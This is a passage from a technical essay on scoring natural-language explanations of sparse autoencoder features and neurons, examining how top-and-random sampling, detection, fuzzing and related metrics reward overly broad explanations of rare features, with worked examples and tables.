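
Whether the missing features should count depends on the purpose. The 460 features that Bricken and colleagues excluded fire fewer than 0.0003 times per token combined, so leaving them out hardly matters to someone who wants to explain most of the model's ordinary activity. It matters more to someone looking for a feature that detects an unusual subject, because a feature that fires only on that subject is among the most likely to be missing from the average.

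## What changes when activating text is added to the scoring set

To keep rare features in the average, researchers have to add text on which those features fire. This makes a feature look far more active than it is, so each false alarm lowers the score much less.

### Why broad explanations score well

Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and its explanation fits all of those tokens and 1% of all tokens overall. Recall is 1, but 99 of every 100 predicted firings are false alarms, so precision is 0.01 and the correlation on random text is about $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.10$.

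Now suppose that half of the examples activate the feature, and that the simulator makes one judgement per example. In a set of 100, it correctly predicts all 50 firings and raises a false alarm on half an example, on average. The correlation is 0.99. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the scoring set consists of firings, and the explanation covers all of them but also fits a share $f$ of everything else, the score is

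$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi + (1-\pi)f}} .$$

On random text $\pi$ is 0.0001, much smaller than $f$, and the false alarms dominate. Raising $\pi$ to 0.5 makes them almost irrelevant.

Simulation scoring is less extreme, because the simulator predicts a value for every token and the feature doesn't fire on most tokens in an activating fragment. The last two columns of the table assume five activating fragments and five silent ones, each 64 tokens long.

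| Share of text that the explanation fits | Random text | Half the examples activating, one judgement each | Every token scored, one firing per activating fragment | Every token scored, 16 firings per activating fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the real firings only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

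How much token-level scoring helps depends on how many tokens the feature fires on in each activating fragment. If it fires on isolated tokens, the score for the explanation that fits 1% of text drops to 0.66, which at least looks imperfect. If it fires on 16 tokens per fragment, the same explanation scores 0.96.

Bricken and colleagues criticized top-and-random scoring in 2023. They noted that a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so the method effectively tests whether the simulator can distinguish the feature's large activations from zero. An explanation can pass that test without being specific or indicating how strong a particular activation will be.

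The people who designed the method knew about this problem. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses this example to argue that the score depends too much on recall, since an explanation that covers every "stop" scores highly. It adds that measuring precision is extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. EleutherAI expects the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

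Bricken and colleagues built a partial remedy into their scoring set. Of its 60 snippets, six came from the top of the feature's activation range, 24 from twelve lower intervals and ten from random text. The other 20 contained the feature's top tokens in different contexts. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't", these would be uses of "stop" without "don't" before it. If the feature fires once in each of the 30 activating snippets, and each of these 20 contains one "stop" on which it doesn't fire, the explanation "the word stop" scores 0.76 instead of nearly 1.

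Counterexamples of this kind expose an explanation that names the right word but leaves out the context. They would do little to show that "sports" is too broad an explanation for a feature that fires only on tennis, because they would contain words such as "serve" in text about restaurants or the army, where the feature doesn't fire and the explanation correctly predicts that it won't.

### Credit for recognising the right passage

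Top fragments can also raise a score when the simulator has no idea which tokens activate the unit. Chen shows this by splitting the correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta} + r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat{\eta}^2} .$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the average true and average predicted activations of fragments, and $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted deviations from those averages. The share of the variance in true activations that lies between fragments is $\eta^2$, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicts a single value throughout each fragment can score at most $\eta$.

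That limit can be high. For example, a unit might be active throughout passages full of numbers, with an average activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5 across tokens. If half of the fragments are such passages and the unit is inactive in the rest, $\eta$ is 0.82. A simulator could reach this score from the explanation "numerical text" by marking every token in those passages, although it would predict none of the variation within them.

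For the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons in Chen's sample, predicting each fragment's true average activity would score 0.288. OpenAI's files list the top fragments first, and a rule that predicts activity on the first five fragments and none on the others scores 0.227. GPT-4, using the explanations, scored 0.160. Chen found the five-fragment rule after looking at the data, which somewhat inflates its score, and GPT-4 probably couldn't use the order of the files. But an explanation that conveys only the topic of the top fragments would give a simulator much the same information as the rule.

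Chen also scored these neurons with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text. Jev did better than GPT-4, mostly because it was better at telling fragments apart. Someone who saw only the overall correlations might conclude that Jev was better at predicting individual tokens.

The way researchers cut out activating text can also reveal which token activates the feature most strongly. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their explanations and scores, stores activating examples as 17-token windows around the strongest activation. In a random sample of 500 features from GPT-2 Small, 91% of these examples peaked on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others would give an average correlation of 0.73 without any explanation. On windows of ordinary web text that Chen cut at random positions, the best rule of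 this kind scored 0.015.

A useful control is to score each feature again with another feature's explanation. On the randomly cut windows, Jev averaged 0.331 over 49 features with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open simulator with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. So most of these scores must come from the explanations. But the control would not detect an explanation that is too broad, because "sports" predicts a tennis feature far better than a random feature's explanation does.

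### Removing labels and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of whether a measure penalizes explanations that are too narrow or too broad. Both tests start with a unit and a concept that describes it well, and every input that contains the concept is labeled. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the labels. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the number of labels has doubled. Both changes make the description worse, so a good measure should give it a lower score.

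All 18 measures were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a drop of more than 0.001 counted as a fall. To pass, a measure had to fall in more than 90% of cases in both tests, on real units and on idealised ones. The real units came from eight settings, six with image models and two with GPT-2 models. The idealised units fired exactly when their concept was present, at five rates from 49.9% to 0.01%.

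For top-and-random scoring, they took 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most, and 25 at random. These are the results for some of the measures:

| Measure | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, idealised | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
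| Spearman correlation | 64% | 67% | 49% | 44% |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of correctly predicted firings divided by the number of inputs with a real or predicted firing) passed both tests. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on firing and silent inputs) and AUC (the chance that a random firing input gets a higher prediction than a random silent one) failed the extra-labels test. Precision and the difference in average activation with and without the concept failed the missing-labels test, as did reversed versions of balanced accuracy and AUC, which treat the activations as predictions of the concept. Plain accuracy failed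 both tests. The results for the remaining two metrics, a measure of mutual information and a reversed precision-recall area, were inconclusive.

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the failing measures become unable to separate good descriptions from bad ones as firing becomes rare. With top-and-random sampling, one can calculate how fast this happens. Nearly all of the idealised unit's top inputs have the right label, so the score can fall only if one of the 25 random inputs receives an extra label.

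| Firing rate | How often the top-and-random score fell | Chance that 25 random inputs include an extra label |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The 44% figure is the average of the middle column, so it depends on which rates the team included. For an SAE feature that fires on one token in 10,000, the relevant figure is close to zero. Adding more inputs would help little if half of them still activate the unit. With unlimited inputs and a firing rate of 1%, doubling the labels lowers the top-and-random correlation only from 1 to 0.99. On random inputs, the correlation falls to 0.71, however rarely the unit fires.

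The 60% for real units is also an average of very different results. In two settings with bird photographs, where every concept applied to at least 5% of the pictures, the score fell in 93% and 94% of cases. In the other six settings it fell in 45% to 51% of cases, roughly as expected if it were equally likely to rise or fall, perhaps because random differences between samples outweighed the extra labels. In the two language-model settings, top-and-random correlation also did poorly on missing labels, at 69% and 75%.

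A real explanation that is too broad covers related things, so random extra labels may seem artificial. The team repeated the test with actual broader categories for 1,000 image classes. Ordinary correlation fell in nearly all cases, and top-and-random correlation fell in 70% of them.

Another of their experiments tested how this affects the choice of explanation. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description and measured how consistently correct pairs ranked above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. With 1,000 image classes, both kinds of sampling were almost perfect. When they added 400 broader categories, ordinary correlation still reached 0.94, but top-and-random correlation dropped to 0.44. Top-and-random correlation could tell classes apart, but it often couldn't tell a class from the broader category that contains it.

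These were output units with known meanings, and the scoring sets had only 50 inputs. The usual 640 tokens are more likely to include an extra label. At a firing rate of 0.1%, the chance of including at least one is about 47% instead of 2.5%, if labels fall on tokens independently. Token-level simulation should therefore do better than the 50-input version, though still badly for most SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues think this bias explains why Huang and colleagues found fairly low F1 scores for explanations with very high simulation scores.

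### Weighting the examples

One can keep the activating text and correct for it afterwards, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that a proper correction would avoid the failure on extra labels. Each token gets a weight $w_t$, equal to how common such tokens are in ordinary text divided by how common they are in the scoring set. The weighted correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t w_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t w_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}} ,$$

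where the averages are weighted too, so that $\bar{a} = \sum_t w_t a_t / \sum_t w_t$.

When Bricken and colleagues tried this with their Spearman scores, they gave each token from the random snippets a weight of 1. They weighted each token from the other snippets by the feature's firing rate multiplied by the share of its firings in the relevant interval of strength. For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, the 90 tokens in the ten random snippets have a total weight of 90, while the 450 tokens in the other fifty have a total weight of at most 0.045. The score therefore depends almost entirely on 90 of the 540 predictions.

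The random snippets may also have been atypical of ordinary text. On average, 12% of the features' activations in them were above zero, compared with the 0.1% expected at a firing rate of one in 1,000. If the snippets were atypical, a weight of 1 was wrong for them.

A small sample gives an erratic score even with correct weights. For example, the feature whose explanation fits 1% of text should score 0.10. If the scoring set has 50 firings and 50 random tokens, each random token has 10,000 times the weight of a firing. In 61% of such sets, none of the random tokens is a false alarm and the weighted score is 1. In another 30%, exactly one is a false alarm and the score is 0.07. The remaining sets score even lower, and no set scores close to 0.10.

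Activating text supplies rare firings, but it doesn't make rare false alarms easier to find, so only more random text can reduce the error they cause in the score. When false alarms far outnumber firings, the score's relative standard error is about $1/(2\sqrt{nf})$, where $n$ is the number of random tokens and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. An error of 10% requires 25 false alarms, which takes about 2,500 random tokens if the rate is 1% and about 25,000 if it is 0.1%.

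Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, chose inputs more efficiently. They wanted people to judge whether images fit an explanation, but estimated that labelling a whole image collection would cost about $600 per explanation. An average is estimated most precisely when each item's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its contribution. For a correlation, that contribution is the product of the standardised activation and the standardised label. The label is unknown in advance, so the team estimated it with a model that matches images to text. After weighting to correct for the unequal chances of selection, this method was about as accurate as random sampling but needed only a thirtieth of the labels. Sampling by activation alone also beat random sampling, though by less.

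The saving may not extend to broad explanations of rare features. The rule treats the average and spread of the labels as known, but both are uncertain when the explanation is broad. For the feature in the example, even perfect preliminary guesses of the labels would lead the rule to take 97% of its sample from real firings and only 1% from false alarms, which is no more false alarms than random sampling would include. The team tested its method on the best-matching category for each neuron, where this matters less. For a suspiciously broad explanation, it would probably be better to draw many inputs from text that the preliminary guesses mark as fitting the explanation, whether or not the unit fires there.

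Mistaken labels cause a similar problem. The team found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were wrong 13% of the time. For a concept present in one image in 1,000, a perfect explanation would then score only about 0.07 with one worker per image, because nearly all the positive labels would be mistakes. The team needed about a fifth as many ratings when it combined several workers' answers with a prior estimate of how common the concept is. With a prior of 1%, for example, two votes out of three make the concept only 6% likely to be present, whereas a majority vote would treat it as certain. A language model that simulates a rare feature also makes false alarms, and the weighted score doesn't separate its mistakes from the explanation's.

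### Random text that must contain an activation

Cunningham and colleagues used no weights, but they required a feature's activation to vary within each random fragment, which changes the comparison again. For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, and never twice in the same fragment, this rule excludes 99.4% of fragments. It removes every fragment where the feature is silent, so predicting that the feature fires in such fragments can't lower an explanation's score. For a unit that is active in every fragment, the rule excludes none.

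In a top-and-random set, the rule can also lower the score of a good explanation, because the random fragments now contain weaker firings and the simulator may not predict lower values for them. For example, each top fragment might have one firing of strength 10 and each random fragment one of strength 3, while the simulator predicts the same value for every firing.

| Explanation | Random fragments silent | Random fragments must contain a firing |
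|---|---|---|
| Fits only the real firings | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Also fits 1% of other tokens | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The correct explanation's score falls by 0.12 and the broad one's rises by 0.03, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.34 to 0.19. The rule can raise or lower an average score depending on the mix of explanations, so subtracting a constant can't correct for it.

### The case for adding activating text

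Bills et al. and Cunningham et al. both found that scores on random text alone are lower than top-and-random scores. Cunningham et al. prefer random text when there is enough of it, but argue that small samples of it understate the true correlation.

A hypothetical unit has faint random activity on every token, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and also fires with strength 10 on one token in 1,000. Its explanation predicts these firings perfectly but doesn't predict the faint activity at all. The explanation scores 0.73 on unlimited text. A random set of 320 tokens contains no firings 73% of the time, and if those sets count as zero, the average score is 0.24. The explanation scores 0.95 on a top-and-random set with five firings in 640 tokens.

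In this example the random-only score is further from the truth, so the objection is sound. It justifies adding activating text to test whether an explanation covers the firings, but it doesn't justify leaving the resulting mixture unweighted. Random-only scores approach the correct value as the sample grows, whereas an unweighted top-and-random score stays too high for a broad explanation no matter how many examples a researcher adds in the same proportions.

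## Scoring rare features by classification

Scoring large samples of random text takes a lot of compute, partly because a simulator has to predict a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed an easier task. They argued that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier that separates text on which a feature fires from text on which it doesn't.

Paulo and colleagues reason that an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so most of its variance lies in whether it fires rather than how strongly. A predictor that gives the feature's average strength whenever it fires, and zero otherwise, should then capture most of the variance. The share it captures is the square of the score derived earlier for a simulator that predicts the same value for every firing. It is 80% when the standard deviation of the strengths is half their mean, but only 50% when the two are equal. For rare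 features this share doesn't depend on the firing rate, so the claim holds only if the strengths are also fairly similar. Their second reason is more convincing. Activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each feature, so an explanation has far more chances to be wrong about text where the feature doesn't fire.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the language model sees five passages at a time, in random order, and marks each one 1 if the explanation fits it and 0 if it doesn't. The test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so the share of correct answers equals the balanced accuracy.

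In fuzzing, the model judges whether every marked token in a passage fits the explanation. Correctly marked passages have marks on tokens that activate the feature, and the others have marks on tokens that don't.

A model can pass detection by recognising the topic of a passage without knowing which token matters, and can pass fuzzing by recognising a word without knowing its context. One feature in Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because". An explanation beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection for this feature. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Marked links were easy to tell from other marked text, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the link activate the feature.

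Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

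Without the token probabilities that the cheaper form needs, simulation costs about 30 times as much as the new methods.

Across 800 explanations, fuzzing had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with simulation, while detection had 0.44. Both fuzzing and simulation depend on finding the right token. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully descriptive, how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. With so few explanations, the 95% interval around each correlation extends more than 0.1 in both directions, so fuzzing may not be the best of the three. The raters also seem to have judged mainly text on which the feature fires, where an overly broad explanation would look good. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that detection and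 fuzzing scores vary widely between draws of examples, so agreement across many features doesn't make any one score dependable.

The marks used in fuzzing can also reveal the answer. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 Small features. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the explanation, while the language models that did the scoring averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and the rule's lead is no longer clear if the marks in the wrongly marked passages were at random positions. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached 0.969.

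The language models may not have used these cues. In a smaller set of 50 features, each of three models was given 11 correctly marked passages with no mark in the middle, and accepted 9 or 10 of them. Eleven passages are too few to settle whether the models used the cues, and accuracy was somewhat higher where the mark count was more useful. Chen proposes giving each wrongly marked passage the same mark positions as a randomly chosen correct one. Rules that use only the marks would then average 0.5, but Chen has not yet built this test.

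### What equal numbers conceal

Suppose a model uses an explanation to classify passages, and it correctly flags 90% of those that activate the feature but also flags 5% of those that don't. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. If the feature activates on one passage in 10,000, a million passages of ordinary text include 100 activating ones. The model flags 90 of these and about 50,000 others, so its precision is about 0.2%.

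Recall is 90% throughout the table. As the false-alarm rate falls, balanced accuracy hardly changes, but precision rises sharply. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 with equal numbers | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | F1 at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.5% | 0.92 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 94.5% | 0.94 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 94.95% | 0.95 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
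| 0.01% | 94.995% | 0.95 | 47% | 0.62 |

The relevant rate is the share of passages that activate the feature, which is higher than the share of tokens. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000 and its firings are spread evenly, it fires in about one in 313 passages of 32 tokens. Precision in the first row would then rise to about 5%, which is still poor.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) shows how much this matters when explanations are put to use. A language model used the explanations to predict which features were active, and its predictions replaced the real activations inside a running model. The features came from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. Only 32 of its 32,768 features were active at a time, so even a 1% false-alarm rate on inactive features would produce more than 300 wrong predictions. The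 actual rate was about 20%, or roughly 6,500 wrong predictions for every 32 active features. Keeping only the more confident predictions preserved some of the model's performance but also removed many correct predictions.

### Precision at the natural rate

A researcher who knows how often a feature fires can correct for the equal numbers. If the share of activating passages is $\pi$, recall is $R$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

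$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Measuring a feature's firing rate doesn't require a language model to judge the text, but measuring a small false-alarm rate requires one to judge many passages. If 100 silent passages produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and precision for a feature that fires on one in 10,000 passages could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 silent passages without an error. At the Llama price in the cost table, that would cost about $1.76 per feature, or $176,000 for 100,000 features, compared with $588 at 100 passages per feature.

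F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve both take precision into account, and both passed the label tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, which balanced accuracy failed. The area is useful when the model gives a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Going through the possible thresholds from strict to lenient, one calculates

$$\sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j ,$$

where $R_j$ and $P_j$ are recall and precision at threshold $j$. But neither measure helps if the test keeps equal numbers. For the model with 5% false alarms, the area is 0.90 on equal numbers and 0.002 at the natural rate.

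In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common belief that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is generally better than AUROC for rare events. They show that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. For a feature that fires often in computer code and occasionally in prose, AUPRC could therefore favour the explanation that works better on code, even if the firings in prose reveal a second concept.

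### Harder negatives

Choosing silent passages that resemble the activating ones exposes false alarms with fewer passages than random sampling does. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", which happens in one passage in 10,000, while "stop" appears without "don't" in one passage in 1,000. The explanation "the word stop" then has a precision of about 9%. But a sample of 100 random silent passages has only a 10% chance of including "stop", so the explanation usually gets a perfect detection score. If every silent passage is chosen to contain "stop", the explanation's balanced accuracy falls to 0.5.

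Paulo and colleagues suggest taking negative examples from text that activates features with similar directions. In an early trial by some of the same researchers, this reduced balanced accuracy from above 80% to about chance. However, similar features often activate on the same text, and the trial did not remove the shared passages from the negatives, so some apparent mistakes were correct answers.

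*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by using as negatives only passages that do not activate the feature being tested. For each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, it used up to 50 activating passages, 50 random negatives and up to 50 harder negatives, which activated a similar feature. One language model wrote the explanations, and another estimated how likely each passage was to activate the feature. Across standard SAEs for eight models, average AUC fell from 0.79 with random negatives to 0.68 with the harder ones. With the two language models' roles swapped, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The explanations therefore distinguish activating passages from random text better than from passages that activate a similar feature.

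How far scores fall on hard negatives depends on the dictionary as well as the explanations. A larger dictionary usually contains closer neighbours, so its features may face a harder test. To estimate precision from a score on hard negatives, the researcher has to multiply each false-alarm rate by how common that kind of text is. Even then, the estimate covers only the kinds of text that the neighbours supply. A very rare feature's neighbours may fire too seldom to provide many passages.

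### Writing text to fit the explanation

If a language model can write passages that fit the explanation, there is no need to search for rare text. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 this way to measure precision. The share of these passages that activate the feature estimates the explanation's precision, and a few dozen passages are enough even for a feature that fires once in a million tokens.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of explanations that fail this test. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but passages a model wrote from this description did not activate it at all. Another feature was described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to "Hates" in film titles. New passages with such titles activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia.

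The clarity score of Puri and colleagues also uses newly written text, so it exposes overly broad descriptions better than their purity score, which uses existing text. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is simply "belt". Purity was high because the passages that activated the feature mentioned belts, while clarity was low because most new passages about belts did not activate it.

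Purity is the area under a precision-recall curve with the roles reversed, so that activation is the prediction and a language model's rating is the truth. The model rates passages from the top and lower levels of the activation range as clearly matching, partly matching or not matching the description. Puri and colleagues then discard the partial matches, as does *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes explanations in a structured language instead of free text. One set of about 288,000 ratings by GPT-4o contained 24,766 partial matches and 19,716 clear ones. Discarding the partial matches would therefore remove more than half of the passages with any sign of the concept, including borderline cases that could show where a vague description is inaccurate.

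A polysemantic feature affects the measures in very different ways. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, half the time on Socrates and half the time on Los Angeles, with equal strength. The vague phrase in the table fits both concepts and 1% of all text. Assume that the model applies every explanation without error, that the new passages it writes are typical of the text an explanation fits, and that half of the passages it rates for purity activate the feature.

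| Explanation | Balanced accuracy | F1 at the natural rate | New passages that activate the feature | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 0.75 | 0.67 | 100% | 0.50 |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Vague phrase | 0.995 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.995 |

Detection and fuzzing both give $(1+c)/2$ to an explanation that covers a share $c$ of the activating passages and raises no false alarms. They penalise a missing concept, but they give an almost perfect score to a phrase that is wrong 99 times out of 100. Testing on new passages penalises such a phrase but, like PRISM's description score, doesn't penalise a missing concept. Using purity together with new passages would catch both mistakes here.

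Larger SAEs seem to make precise descriptions harder to write. In Puri and colleagues' comparison of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average clarity fell from 0.57 with about 16,000 features to 0.46 with about 65,000, but purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. They suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely and that the explainer fails to express the distinctions.

### When the feature misses its own concept

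If new text that fits a feature's description fails to activate the feature, the description may be wrong, or it may correctly name a concept while the feature responds to only some instances of it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* separates these possibilities by leaving out the description. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 passages that activate a feature, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with probabilities weighted by activation strength, and writes ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. This estimates the precision that an ideal explanation would have as a classifier.

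The experiment covered 2,061 features of an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity, which correlated only weakly (0.24) with an automated explanation score. Of the 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the 23, but it may explain some of the 82, because with only ten passages per feature, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer.

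To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, human judges compared them with the originals. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. This suggests that the failures usually came from the features rather than the passages. A known cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one, so that a mathematics feature, for example, stops firing on algebra.

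Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. But these averages leave out the rarest features. To be included, a feature needed 15 examples from 2 million tokens, or at least one per 133,000 tokens or so, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it after being shortened. These rules excluded 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the larger ones. Testing features on newly written text takes less work, but the model that writes it still needs real examples to imitate.

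High sensitivity is weak evidence that a feature is monosemantic. If the 15 examples include both Socrates and Los Angeles, the model can write about both and the feature will fire every time, just as it would if the examples included only Socrates.

### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue that a feature is interpretable if people can tell what activates it, even if nobody can describe the pattern in a short sentence. In their main test, a judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one intruder that activates other features but not this one. All five passages have marked tokens, and the four activating ones come from the same decile of activation strength. The score is how often the judge identifies the intruder, and random guessing would score 20%.

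On 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time in the strongest deciles. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. This is higher than the 0.69 for fuzzing, but here the people and the model did the same task, which makes agreement easier.

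Polysemanticity does lower the score on this test. Suppose a feature fires equally often on two unrelated concepts, and an ideal judge guesses at random among the passages that share no concept with any other. The four examples split two and two in 3/8 of the draws and all share a concept in 1/8. In these draws only the intruder stands alone, so the judge always finds it. In the other half, one example also stands alone, so the judge is right half of the time. The average accuracy is 75%, compared with 100% for a feature with one concept and 29% for a feature with ten equally frequent concepts.

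However, taking all four examples from one decile can hide a second concept. The unit from the earlier sections fires with strength 10 on concept A, which causes 20% of its firings, and with strength 3 on concept B. Its top two deciles contain only A and the other eight contain only B, so the four examples always share a concept and the unit gets a perfect score.

A variation by Paulo and Belrose could expose such a unit. The judge sees five passages that all activate the feature and has to find the one from a different decile of activation strength. If every firing meant the same thing, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 51% of the time when the odd passage came from the weakest decile and the other four from the strongest. Paulo and Belrose take this as evidence that most features are not both monosemantic and simply on or off. The result doesn't show whether the weaker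 firings belong to a second concept, a milder form of the first, or noise. With the deciles reversed, Llama succeeded only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, so the difference between weak and strong firings isn't simply one of degree.

Finding intruders still requires a capable language model and enough activating text to fill each decile. A faster version uses a small embedding model to check whether activating passages are closer to one another than to non-activating ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude on the same measure. Paulo and Belrose think the embedding model gives too little weight to which token activates the feature.

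## Whether the scores compare neurons fairly with SAE features

Most of these scores work for neurons as well as SAE features, and researchers have used them to argue that SAE features are easier to interpret. Much of the case for training SAEs rests on that comparison. But the two kinds of unit differ in how often they fire, how many concepts they respond to, and whether a threshold sets their weak activations to zero. Researchers also drop some features before scoring. Each of these can change a score without changing how easy a unit is to understand.

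### The scores behind the claim

Bricken and colleagues compared the features of their one-layer model with its 512 neurons in three ways. First, a blinded annotator rated the units on a 14-point scale. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the annotator could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. Second, Claude's simulated activations correlated better with the real ones for features than for neurons. Third, Claude used each explanation to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

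Firing rates can't easily explain the third result, because the test for every unit used 50 promoted tokens and 50 random ones. The rating scale is easier to object to, because up to three of its points are for a specific interpretation, and a unit that fires on nearly half of all text is unlikely to get them. Without those points, the median feature would still score at least 9 and the median neuron 0.

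*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, reports the same pattern in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, 100 random features were more interpretable than 100 random neurons, and the features' activations were more specific. When the team inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly studied a different part of the model, the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In the small model Pythia-70M, this vector has 512 entries. The researchers compared the scores of 150 SAE features per layer with those of the entries themselves, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The features scored far higher in early layers, but by layer 4 they only matched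 independent component analysis, and in the last layer the improvement was minimal. The researchers also studied the MLP sublayers, which contain the model's neurons in the usual sense. Many features there scored higher than the neurons, but many others never fired.

Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser before scoring them. They counted a neuron as firing on a token only if it was among the 32 most active neurons for that token, or among the 256 most active in another version.

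| Units | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
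| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |

In Llama, three-quarters of the neurons scored 0.62 or less on fuzzing, while three-quarters of the features scored at least 0.69.

### The residual-stream case of 2023

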